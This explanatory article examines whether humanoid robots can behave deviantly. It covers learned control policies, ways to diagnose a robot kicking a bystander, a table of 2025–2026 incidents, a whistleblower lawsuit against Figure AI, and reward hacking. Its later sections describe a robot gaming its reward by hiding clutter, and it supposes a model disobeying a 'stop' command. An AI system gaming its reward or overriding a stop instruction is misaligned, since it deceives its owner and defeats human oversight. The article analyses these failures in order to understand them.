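# Could humanoid robots develop deviant or unpredictable behaviour? What incidents, experiments and fiction show

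## Faults, human errors and learned misbehaviour in humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two legs, two arms and a head. A lifelike face is optional. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines humanoids by what their bodies can do in places built for people, such as climbing stairs and handling tools, and by postures that people can read. Production has grown quickly. The research firm Omdia found that two Chinese makers, AGIBOT and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025 (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). Few of these machines do ordinary jobs yet. Entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

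Engineers used to program a robot's movements in advance. Today's humanoids learn much of their behaviour through training, and nobody has specified how they will move in every situation. This is one reason people fear that such robots could turn on them. Whether an instance of bad behaviour supports that fear depends on its cause, and a broken sensor can produce the same alarming movement as a badly trained controller.

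### What moves a humanoid

Electric motors turn the joints. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, an inertial unit measures tilt and acceleration, and cameras, microphones and touch sensors provide the remaining sensor data. A two-legged robot falls over unless its motors keep correcting its balance, so even standing still requires continuous control and, as Liu and colleagues point out, steadily drains the battery.

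A robot's policy is the function that turns what its sensors detect into its next movement. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. One main way to train it is imitation, in which a person demonstrates the task and a computer adjusts the parameters until the network's output resembles the demonstration. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries movements, a program scores them, and movements that earn a higher score become more likely. The score, called the reward, stands in for what the designer wants.

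*Humanoid SRL* (2026), a paper on humanoids with extra limbs, sets this out in the usual notation. At time $t$ the robot and its surroundings are in a state $s_t$, which the robot cannot observe in full. It receives an observation $o_t$, and the policy $\pi$ supplies an action $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$. The world moves on to a new state, and the program pays out a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

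$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two features of this matter for everything that follows. The designer's wishes appear in the formula only through $r$, so whatever the designer forgot to score has no weight at all. And the symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from": the policy is a set of probabilities, so the same observation can lead to different movements.

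Most of the trial and error happens in simulation, where a fall does no damage. In *Humanoid SRL*, a "teacher" policy trains with information that only a simulator can supply, while a "student" policy learns to imitate it from what a real robot could measure. Only the student runs on the robot. Its inputs are body measurements, its own recent actions and the targets for the task, but not the reward. A robot working under such a policy therefore receives no reward, although its behaviour comes from training that used rewards.

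Larger systems stack several models. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the American robot maker Figure describes three layers in its own product. The top layer interprets the scene and the spoken request and sets goals such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it". The middle layer turns camera images and touch into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The lowest layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this layer on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes a single network that takes in images, body sensing and a language prompt and produces movements for the Atlas robot's whole body 30 times a second. A network that turns images and an instruction directly into movement is called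 a vision-language-action model. Some robots instead use a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, to choose the steps of a task and leave the movement to other software.

A robot's behaviour can be scripted or teleoperated as well as learned. In scripted behaviour, the robot plays back a movement that a person or a planning program fixed beforehand. Figure claims that most humanoids seen jumping and dancing replay motions planned offline with little feedback, though it is describing its competitors. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. The Unitree system covered in UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* copies the movements of an operator who wears sensors on arms, legs and torso. Boston Dynamics also uses teleoperation for training, collecting demonstrations from people who steer Atlas through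 virtual-reality equipment. One robot can combine all three kinds of behaviour within a minute. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes robot systems in which a model that handles images and text selects either a learned policy or a scripted skill at each step.

### Learning in use

Most robots cannot learn on the job, although people often imagine that this is how they go wrong. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers train most vision-language-action policies once, on a fixed set of skills, and deploy them without further updates. An experiment in the paper gives a good reason for this caution. A model that learned ten handling tasks one after another, with no protection for old skills, ended with 78% success on the tenth task and zero on the other nine. When trained on all ten together, it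 averaged 89.6%.

There are a growing number of exceptions. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran 16 two-armed AGIBOT robots on eight tasks. They pooled the robots' successes, failures and human corrections, and kept sending an updated policy back to the whole group, which reached an average success rate of 95%. Behaviour can also change while every parameter stays fixed. *VLRLA* (2026) proposes a robot model whose movements depend on a stored memory of earlier attempts and the rewards they earned. Robots running the same software can therefore behave differently, and anyone who investigates an accident with such a robot needs the exact version of its policy and the contents of its memory.

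### One measure of progress

On 19 April 2025, a robot named Tiangong Ultra won the first humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Beijing Municipal Government, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing*, 2025). Exactly a year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, Associated Press reported. It was about 3.2 times as fast as Tiangong Ultra and beat the human record of roughly 57 minutes.

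The two races were slightly different tests. In 2025, operators had to guide most of the robots throughout, and only six teams finished, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine China Today. The 2026 winner found its own way round the course, as did about 40% of the field. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line before it, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but Macao News' *Shenzhen's Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* explains that the rules multiply remote-controlled times by 1.2, which gave that robot an adjusted time of just under 58 minutes. The 2026 winner also hit a railing near the end, and people helped it up.

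A fast run in a closed lane is poor evidence of how a robot behaves in a crowd, but it helps show how much harm a mistake could do. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot of the same weight has about ten times as much at the 2026 pace as at the 2025 pace.

### Five ways to kick a bystander

Suppose a humanoid is performing at a trade fair when its right leg swings out and strikes a visitor. The strike could have at least five causes, which engineers can tell apart using the robot's records. The joint log records, many times a second, the angle commanded by the software and the angle measured by the encoder. The radio log records the operator's commands and their times. There may also be a motion script, a file containing a stored movement. Engineers can replay the incident in a simulator if they have a copy of the policy and the recorded sensor readings. If a language model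 chose the robot's actions, its written reasoning may also survive.

The first possibility is a fault, meaning a part or program that does not work as specified. The joint log would then show that the software commanded a short step and the hip did something else. A faulty sensor is harder to detect. If the encoder wrongly reports that the leg has swung backwards, the policy commands a sharp forward swing, which would have been the correct response to a true reading, and the motor does exactly what it was commanded to do. Engineers can detect the fault if readings from a second sensor, such as the inertial unit, do not fit the encoder's, or if the kick disappears when they replay the event using the leg's real position.

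Operator and communication errors can occur while the hardware is working correctly. An operator may press the wrong button, or steer a leg while looking at another robot. A radio link that drops out counts as a fault, but a link can work as specified and still deliver a command too late or to the wrong machine. Unitree gives a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds for its body-copying system, and a foot moving at five metres a second travels up to half a metre in that time. The company advises people to keep two to three metres away.

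For human errors, the radio log matters most, and engineers should read it at both ends. In the multi-robot trials of *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one workstation sent commands to all the robots over a network, while each robot ran an identical walking policy on its own computer. In such a system, the workstation's log records what the operator sent, and the robot's log records what arrived and how the policy responded. A deliberate command to kick, whether from the operator or an intruder on the network, would also appear in the radio log, and would be human misconduct carried out through the robot. Manufacturers have an interest in attributing failures to human error. When a Unitree G1 fell at the start of the 2025 Beijing half marathon, the company blamed mishandling by a third-party team, according to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's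 first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025).

The kick may also have been a scripted part of the show, carried out correctly in an unsafe place. If so, the joint log would match the motion script almost line by line. Nothing would have malfunctioned, and no operator would have sent a wrong command during the routine. Somebody would have started a martial-arts display with a visitor within reach of the robot's leg, using a script that didn't check for one. Learned routines can be nearly as rigid. Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chip maker Nvidia, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot trained in simulation performs a practised routine superbly until a kerb, a wall or a small child gets in the way.

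Learned misbehaviour is unwanted behaviour from a policy or model that is running exactly as trained, on working hardware. Older safety engineering mostly dealt with parts that fail. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots run by AI, uses the term "behavioural safety" for hazards that come from the system's own decisions. In our example, the sign of learned misbehaviour is that the same policy produces the kick again when engineers replay the same accurate sensor readings. One replay may not be enough, because models like the one in Atlas build each movement by refining random numbers. Engineers therefore have to save those numbers or repeat the replay many times and count the kicks.

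A reproducible kick still needs an explanation, and there are three main candidates.

- Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it meets in use. Perhaps the fair had thick carpet, and the policy had only ever walked on hard floors. The test is to swap the carpet for a hard floor in the simulator and see whether the kick goes away. Shifts of this sort are routine. *FRoM-W1* (2026), which tried out motion policies on Unitree's H1 and G1 robots, found that half-squats and fast running often became unstable on the real machines even when they worked in simulation.
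- Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Imagine a reward that pays for forward speed and for staying upright and deducts a little for energy. Flinging a leg out sideways may be a cheap way to recover from a stumble, and with no term for people standing nearby, the flailing policy scores better than a careful one. In that case the kick also turns up under training conditions, on the hard floor, with a good score next to it. Changing the floor will not cure it. Changing the reward and retraining might.
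- A misreading of a scene or instruction starts higher up. The visitor said "kick the ball" and the model took a child's red bag for the ball. The leg then did exactly what the model had asked of it. Engineers would look for the error in the camera images and in whatever the model recorded about them.

Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating a humanoid's reasoning, planning and execution separately, partly because this shows where a failure began. This is good advice, but some designs make it hard to follow. The top layer of Figure's system passes its goals down as lists of numbers, so there may be no text at that point for an investigator to read.

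Disobedience is action against an instruction that the system has received and registered. The word doesn't imply consciousness or malice, but applying it requires considerable evidence. Suppose a member of staff shouted "stop" before the kick. Investigators would need an audio or radio log of the command arriving, and system records showing that it registered as an instruction. The robot must also have had time to comply, because a leg in full swing cannot halt at once. A balance policy that takes no verbal input cannot disobey a shout. If the language model's recorded reasoning included a statement that it had been told to stop but would finish the routine first, that would be strong evidence, though not conclusive, because the text is another output of the model and may leave out what actually determined the choice. Engineers could also rerun the scene with a plainer command. If the robot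 then stops, it more likely misread the original command. Disobedience may well result from training, so it overlaps with learned misbehaviour, but the registered instruction distinguishes it.

### Why the video rarely settles it

A bystander's phone video would show the same kick in all five cases. It would not show the commanded angle or the operator's hands, and it would usually start too late to include the instruction. Footage from the makers is not much better. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small outlet's count of ten makers' videos, found that five did not state whether the robot was acting by itself. Three did, all of them from Figure, and none indicated when a person was steering. The sample is tiny and the outlet obscure, but anyone can watch two Honor robots run, one with a remote operator and one without, and see that their strides do not reveal which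 is which.

Liu and colleagues write that a humanoid's human-like body and motion lead people to attribute intent and understanding to it. A flailing leg therefore looks like a kick aimed at someone in a way that a swinging crane does not.

Even with complete records, there may be no single cause to find. Suppose a worn knee motor in the trade-fair robot delivers less force than specified. The policy never trained with a weak knee, so it throws the other leg out to keep the robot balanced. The operator had also let visitors come within a metre. A fault, a distribution shift and a human error all contributed to the incident, and the logs contain evidence of each. Feng and colleagues treat such chains as normal in these machines. In one of their examples, false signals injected into a sensor create a phantom obstacle, and the planning software brakes hard to avoid it. For the trade-fair robot,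 investigators can change one condition at a time in the simulator to see which changes prevent the strike, and often several will.

### Three meanings of "deviant"

Public argument about deviant robots tends to confuse three claims: that people could not predict what the robot would do, that it acted contrary to its designer's intention, and that it was pursuing a purpose of its own. One can be true when another is false. The scripted kick shocked the visitor, but anyone who had opened the file could have predicted it. A policy that hacks its reward acts contrary to the designer's intention, yet can do so with perfect regularity. A policy that draws its movements at random from a range of safe ones is unpredictable in detail but does what its maker wanted.

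The third claim is what people have in mind when they speak of robots turning on them, but a single kick is hardly evidence either way. To show a purpose, the robot would have to work towards the same result from different starting points and find another route when someone blocked the first, for example by following a visitor who steps back or walking round a barrier. Even that would not show that the purpose was the robot's own, because makers build in persistence. A robot that tries a second grip when the first one slips is pursuing a goal that a person gave it. An investigator would also have to go back through the instructions, the script and the reward and find that none of them accounts for the purpose.

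## Recorded incidents with humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

The engineers who examined the imaginary trade-fair robot had joint logs, radio logs and a copy of the policy. The public record of real incidents consists mostly of short videos and a sentence or two about the cause, often from someone with a stake in the explanation. Press coverage of the ten incidents in the table below quotes no joint or radio logs.

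The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups press articles about an AI-related event under a short summary labelled as AI-generated. According to the summary for the earliest case in the table, the OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, a Unitree H1 attacked a visitor who had held out a hand to it at a festival in Tianjin, because of a programming or sensor error. The summary does not identify who established that cause. A passage in *Malfunction*, from the German technology site heise, evidently concerns the same event but describes a robot moving towards a crowd until security staff pulled it away. The monitor is also the source for a collision in Chengdu (the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*) and for the stated cause of a crash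 in Beijing (the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*).

The last column of the table gives one of the five causes from the trade-fair example (fault, operator or communication error, script, learned misbehaviour, disobedience), or "unknown" if the evidence is not enough to identify one.

| Date and place | Robot | What people saw | Injury | Stated cause | Who stated it | Best fit |
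|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Tianjin | Unitree H1 | Moved at people behind a festival barrier or in a crowd | None reported | Programming or sensor error | Nobody named | Unknown |
| Reported May 2025, a factory in China | Unitree H1 | Flailed while hanging from a frame | None | Probably an error in the code | heise, with no named source | Unknown |
| July 2025, a test session | Unitree H1, "DeREK" | Thrashed under a crane, which came down | None reported | Full-body policy run with the feet off the ground | Cix Liv, the robot's handler | Learned misbehaviour, set off by a human error |
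| December 2025, China | Unitree G1 | Kicked the man whose movements it was copying | Pain | Delay in the copying | Press reports | Communication error |
| Reported February 2026, Chengdu | Not named | Collided with an elderly spectator | Yes, severity not given | "Malfunction" | OECD summary | Unknown |
| 21 March 2026, Shaanxi | Unitree G1 | Hit a boy in the face while spinning | Blow to the face | Nothing specific | Nobody | Unknown |
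| April 2026, Xi'an | Not named | Pulled a student into a hug | None | Radio interference from drones | The company that supplied it | Unknown |
| Reported June 2026, Xinjiang | Unitree G1 | Kicked a child in the stomach | Not serious | Worked "as intended" | Unnamed engineers | Script, tentatively |
| August 2026, Beijing | A sprinting robot | Overran its stopping zone, hit a barrier and buckled | None reported | Technical failure | OECD summary | Unknown |
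| September 2026, Shaoxing | Unitree, or Chinese Academy of Sciences | Spinning kicks knocked a device out of an engineer's hand | None reported | Apparent malfunction | Press reports | Unknown |

Robots struck four people in these incidents: an engineer, an elderly spectator and two children. No report describes a serious injury, though the severity in Chengdu is unclear. The causes of seven of the ten incidents remain unknown. None of the incidents fits disobedience, because no report mentions a robot registering an instruction and then acting against it.

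Reports of the Shaoxing incident differ even on whose robot it was and what it kicked. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* describes a Unitree machine that began spinning and kicking just after a movement test started. Its feet passed close to the engineer's face and sent his mobile phone flying several metres. ChinaTechNews's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and describes it kicking a remote control. If the engineer was holding the remote, he could have started a stored kicking routine by pressing the wrong button, and the robot would have been following his command.

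The Beijing crash happened while a robot was practising for a humanoid sports competition. According to Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems*, it ran past its stopping zone at full speed and appeared to fold at the waist. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, adds that it landed on its back in a shower of sparks. A worn motor, a late stop command or a policy with very little training in braking could have caused the overrun. The OECD summary attributes this crash and another robot's erratic thrashing, around the time of the World Robot Conference in Beijing, to the same unspecified "technical failures".

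Two newer incidents look more like mechanical faults. On 22 October 2026, a day after Unitree unveiled its H2-X, the robot stumbled in a side flip during a kung fu show in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*. Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* cites TechNode's explanation that landing can load the legs with thousands of newtons, and that a posture correction that comes a fraction of a second late can overload the pin in the leg joint. If that happened here, a control error broke a part that had no defect. On 2 November, a G1 overheated in a climbing competition on Mount Tai, on a route with more than 3,100 steps, and event staff carried it down on a stretcher. Unitree suggested that this development version may not have been tuned for the event but did not identify the part that overheated,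 according to de Boer's *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*.

### The suspended H1

The best-explained incident on record involved an H1 called DeREK, which began to thrash while hanging from a crane, knocked over equipment, flung boxes across the room and brought the crane down. Its handler, Cix Liv, wrote on X that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", according to Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session*. The article adds only that this seems to have sent the balance system into a feedback loop. Nobody has published the policy, but the general mechanics of the failure are simple enough to work through.

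A full-body policy controls the arms and legs together. Engineers normally train one on a simulated robot with a floor under it, so every balance correction it learns relies on the floor pushing back.

1. On the floor, the robot tips slightly forward and the inertial unit reports the tilt. The policy commands the ankles to press the toes down. The floor pushes back and turns the body upright, so the next reading is smaller and so is the next correction.
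2. In the air, the robot hangs a little off vertical and the policy gives the same command. The foot pivots freely, nothing pushes back, and the tilt stays.
3. During training, a tilt that persisted despite the ankle correction usually meant that the robot was falling. A large, fast step would have earned a good score there, so the policy throws a leg forward.
4. On the floor, that leg would land and catch the body. In the air it keeps going. It also moves very fast, because the motor is using the force it needs for a whole body to swing a single leg. The hip motor pushes the leg forwards and the lower torso backwards, which makes the torso lean further forward. The correction has now increased the tilt that it was meant to remove.
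5. The larger tilt calls for a stronger correction, and the arms join in. Eventually the leg reaches the end of its travel, the body swings back on its strap and the tilt changes direction. The policy then throws the limbs the other way.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this can grow. Let $e_k$ be the tilt at control step $k$. On the floor, each correction removes a fraction $b$ of the tilt, so

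$$e_{k+1} = (1-b)\,e_k.$$

With $b = 0.5$, one degree shrinks to about a thousandth of a degree in ten steps. In the air, the floor's contribution disappears and the reaction to the swinging limbs adds a fraction $c$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1+c)\,e_k.$$

With $c = 0.1$, one degree becomes almost 11 degrees after 25 steps, which is half a second if the policy runs 50 times a second. The numbers are invented, and a real robot has dozens of joints and delays between them, but the change of sign is what matters. With $c = 0$ the tilt would persist without growing, which is why a robot hanging in the air can, under some policies, just hold an odd pose.

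On this account, the hardware worked and the thrashing was learned misbehaviour: training had shaped how the policy responded to an extreme distribution shift (a missing floor), which a person caused by starting the policy at the wrong moment. Dynamic Business' term, "programming error", is imprecise, since there may have been no faulty code to correct. The account rests on one post by a man who also asked people in it to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs, and Dynamic Business leaves open whether the incident was a publicity stunt. But anyone with a full-body policy and a simulator could check whether hanging the robot up produces the same flailing.

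The same explanation might apply to the H1 that flailed in a Chinese factory two months earlier, since that robot was also suspended. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* attributes its behaviour to badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance it, which would fit, but gives no source. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes what appears to be the same video and adds that the technicians entered a command, nothing happened, and the arms began to flail several seconds later. The slow start might mean that a policy's error was building up from a tiny tilt, but it might equally mean that the command was delayed. heise thought an error in the code was likely, but this was also a guess.

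### The hug in Xi'an

In April 2026, a humanoid robot was performing with students at a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University when it walked up to a young woman and pulled her into a hug. Staff separated them. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports three explanations. A university employee said that the AI program had malfunctioned and that the move was not in the routine. The supplier, a company founded by alumni, denied having arranged the hug and suggested that drones flying at the venue had disrupted the robot's signals. Gao Huan, who helps run an intelligent systems laboratory at Chongqing Normal University, thought the cause was more likely to be an anomaly in motion control, a deviation in execution or too few safety measures on site than "independent awareness".

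Interference alone is a poor explanation for the hug. Digital radio links usually attach a check number to each message, and the receiver discards messages that arrive damaged, so interference tends to delay or block commands and rarely turns one into another. The arm movement would have had to come from something else. Perhaps the dance included a step in which the robot opened and closed its arms, and the robot missed a command to stop or turn and performed that step in the wrong place. The supplier had an obvious commercial reason to prefer a cause outside its own product, but it could support its theory with the radio logs from both ends and a list of the drones' frequencies.

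Gao asked why the robot could still touch a person after its behaviour had become abnormal. This is a good question whichever explanation is right, because engineers can program a robot to stand still when it loses its link. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* gives drone interference as the established cause, although the supplier called it only a possible one.

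There is better evidence of a communication problem in the December 2025 kick, when a G1 copying an engineer's movements in a martial-arts test kicked him in the groin. The OECD monitor's entry, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, includes a report from the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress, which the monitor summarises as a technical delay that mistimed the movement. The robot kicked because the engineer had just done so, but the delay alone cannot explain why it hit him. If the delay was close to the tenth of a second that Unitree quotes for its newer body-copying system, he could have moved only a short distance in that time, so he was probably already within reach of the robot's leg.

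### The kick in Xinjiang

A G1 in a clown wig was performing for a crowd in Xinjiang when it spun round and kicked a child in the stomach. The child doubled over and fell, and the robot backed away. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the child was not seriously injured. According to a subheading, "engineers" said the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article is mostly jokes, names no engineer and does not mention the claim again.

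If the engineers exist and were right, that would rule out a broken joint or a false sensor reading, and the most likely cause would be a routine that included a spin kick. An operator could also have triggered the kick by hand. In both cases, a person made the dangerous decision, either to start a martial-arts routine with children within reach or to let them come closer while it ran. The kick could also have been a learned recovery from a stumble, but engineers would be unlikely to describe that as intended.

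That the robot worked "as intended" is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. The G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and its joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque, according to figures Prada takes from Futurism. At the end of a leg about 60 centimetres long, that torque amounts to a steady push of some 170 newtons, roughly the weight of 17 kilograms, and a foot already moving fast hits harder. Since nothing was broken, preventing another kick of this kind depends on keeping people out of range rather than repairing the robot.

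The boy in Shaanxi may have had the same sort of accident in March. Infobae reported that during a choreographed dance, a G1 unexpectedly turned towards the front row with an arm out, hit one child in the face and brushed another's. The robot may have departed from its script, or the audience may have been surprised because they didn't know the script. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the motion file.

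### "Attack" and "goes rogue"

Headlines about these incidents often attribute a motive to the robot that the text below them rejects. Infobae's headline refers to five cases in which a robot attacked a human, but the article's second paragraph attributes such episodes to technical failures or programming errors and rules out a decision by the machine. The OECD monitor's title uses the word "attacks" for the Tianjin robot, while the summary describes a programming or sensor error. Another OECD summary states that the factory H1 "attacked an engineer", then attributes the incident to an auto-correction system. Prada's article embeds a Reddit post titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child" directly under the claim that the robot worked as intended.

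The Shaoxing kicks missed the engineer. Organiser covered them in *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026), and HuffPost Greece wrote in its headline that the robot "went crazy". In the headlines the OECD monitor lists for the December kick, a Taiwanese outlet announced that a Chinese AI robot had rebelled, while VnExpress reported that a robot had kicked its teleoperator. VnExpress's wording gives most of the explanation, since it shows that a person was controlling the robot.

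In September 2026, the Spanish outlet Qué! reported in *Un robot humanoide viral agrede a un humano* that a humanoid robot almost two metres tall had assaulted a person. The robot struck the person in a cage in San Francisco, so they had probably agreed to some kind of fight.

A video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, looks more like retaliation than any other incident in the table. According to Infobae, a customer shakes hands with an assistant and then offers his hand to a robot. When the robot does not raise its own, he shoves its shoulder. Seconds later it takes up a fighting stance and advances on him, kicking and slapping, until two employees restrain it. Only viewers have suggested that the scene was staged, and one called it "pure show". They may be wrong, but a colleague off camera could have produced the same scene by using a remote control to start a fighting routine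 after the shove. A robot that follows the person who pushed it would start to meet the test for a purpose, but viewers cannot tell from the video whether that purpose was the robot's or a colleague's.

At IROS 2026, an academic robotics conference, a Unitree G1 dressed in a helmet and boxing gloves kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* concludes that the footage cannot establish whether an operator ordered the kick, the robot's software chose to remove an obstacle by force, or the balance system produced the kick as a reflex. Neither Unitree nor the drone's maker has commented. If the software did choose the kick, the incident would be more worrying than most of those in the table, because a robot among people should stop or go round an obstacle.

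### Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI

Companies see many more malfunctions than the public does, and Robert Gruendel alleges some of them in a lawsuit against Figure, the maker of the Helix system. Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could badly injure people. No court had tested his claims when the press reported them.

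Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. In July 2025 he ran impact tests on a Figure robot. He claims that it moved at superhuman speed and generated twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

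A blog post, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’: Lawsuit Claims Figure AI Hid Extreme Robot Dangers*, reports further allegations from the filing. One robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Figure allegedly dropped plans to certify an emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Gruendel also claims that executives showed investors a detailed safety plan and weakened it after the investment round closed.

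Figure denies all this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says Figure gave him a raise of $10,000 a year and a favourable review in late July, then fired him on 2 September, citing a change in business direction. If the documents confirm this, the company has given two different reasons for the dismissal, which would help his claim of retaliation but would not show that he was right about the robots. In its defence, Figure could cite a public post from June 2025 in which he praised its "safety-forward approach", although he was writing about the battery.

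The alleged punch to the refrigerator is more relevant to deviant behaviour than the skull figure, which comes from a test of how hard the robot can hit and provides no evidence about why it might hit someone. The punch would be a case of unwanted movement near a person, but the published extracts attribute it only to a malfunction, which could mean a broken encoder, a bad policy or a wrong command. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial. A trial might bring out Figure's own test records, which would be more informative than anything in the table. Figure had not filed a response when the blog post appeared, shortly after the suit began. Press coverage then faded, so the present state of the case is unclear, and there may have been unreported rulings or a settlement.

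### Counting incidents without counting hours

Judging whether humanoids are becoming more dangerous would require dividing the number of incidents by the hours that robots spent near people. Nobody publishes those hours, and the incident count is unreliable. Suppose 10,000 humanoids, about as many as the two largest Chinese makers shipped in 2025, each ran for an hour a day, or 3.65 million hours in total over a year. Robots struck the four people in the table within a single year, so the rate would be roughly one strike per 900,000 hours. If the robots ran for only ten minutes a day and the press reported one strike in twenty, the rate would be one per 7,600 hours, about 120 times as high, and the public record doesn't favour either estimate.

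The selection of incidents is also skewed. Open Magazine notes that viral clips of humanoids usually show something going wrong, so uneventful shows get little attention. Laboratory accidents are probably under-represented because, according to heise, reports and videos of them don't normally reach the public. Of the ten incidents, at least six involved a Unitree robot and nine happened in China, which may only reflect who sells the most robots and where people film them.

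The OECD monitor cannot correct for any of this, because its machine-written summaries depend on the same press reports. Its entry on the December kick lists 21 articles. The software classed 16 as an "incident", one as a "hazard" and four as background, including a forecast of technology trends for 2026. Three of the articles had almost the same headline, but the software classed two as describing an injury and one as not. Some of its notes describe a malfunction, and others describe harm from ordinary use. One note gives the cause as an error in measuring distance, another as a delay. The entry on DeREK, the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, omits the handler's explanation. The monitor also has an entry for Gruendel's complaint, the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), so anyone who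 counts entries will count a lawsuit as an event involving a robot.

Press reports on the ten incidents mention no official investigation. This is weak evidence that none took place, because a local safety inspector in Chengdu or Xinjiang might never publish one. An inquiry can identify the cause, as one did for an older accident in Infobae's list. In 2021, a non-humanoid industrial robot at Tesla's factory in Texas pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm, according to witnesses whose account became public in 2023. An official report established that someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line.

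## Training experiments in which robots learned unwanted behaviour

Training experiments provide much of the information missing from the incident reports. Researchers who train a robot in a simulator know the reward, keep every version of the policy and can rerun any moment, so they can identify learned misbehaviour with some confidence. But nearly all of this work happens in simulation, and some of it involves no robot at all.

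### How a higher reward can mean a worse result

In a hypothetical example, a household robot finds toys and papers on the floor every evening. It receives a reward for a clear floor, minus a small penalty for the time taken, but its owner wants her things in their proper places. The robot could learn any of three habits, shown in the table with invented numbers.

| Habit | True value to the owner | Reward |
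|---|---|---|
| Tidies properly | 10 | 8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the clutter | −2 | 10 |

A robot rewarded for clearing the floor quickly earns more by pushing everything under the sofa than by tidying, which takes longer. Its owner then has to hunt for her papers and would have been better off with a robot that did nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot trained to minimise visible clutter hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

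With the same reward and hardware, the robot learns to tidy if it discovers only the first two habits during training, but learns to hide the clutter if it also discovers the third.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect over time. A reward is hackable, relative to what the designer values, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

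$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) < J_{\text{reward}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If $\pi$ is tidying and $\pi'$ is hiding, the conditions are 8 < 10 and 10 > −2. The robot can also shift gradually from tidying to hiding. If it hides the clutter on a fraction $h$ of evenings and tidies on the rest, it earns a reward of $8 + 2h$ and is worth $10 - 12h$ to its owner. Every small increase in $h$ raises the reward, so training keeps increasing $h$, and the program that adjusts the policy never calculates the value to the owner.

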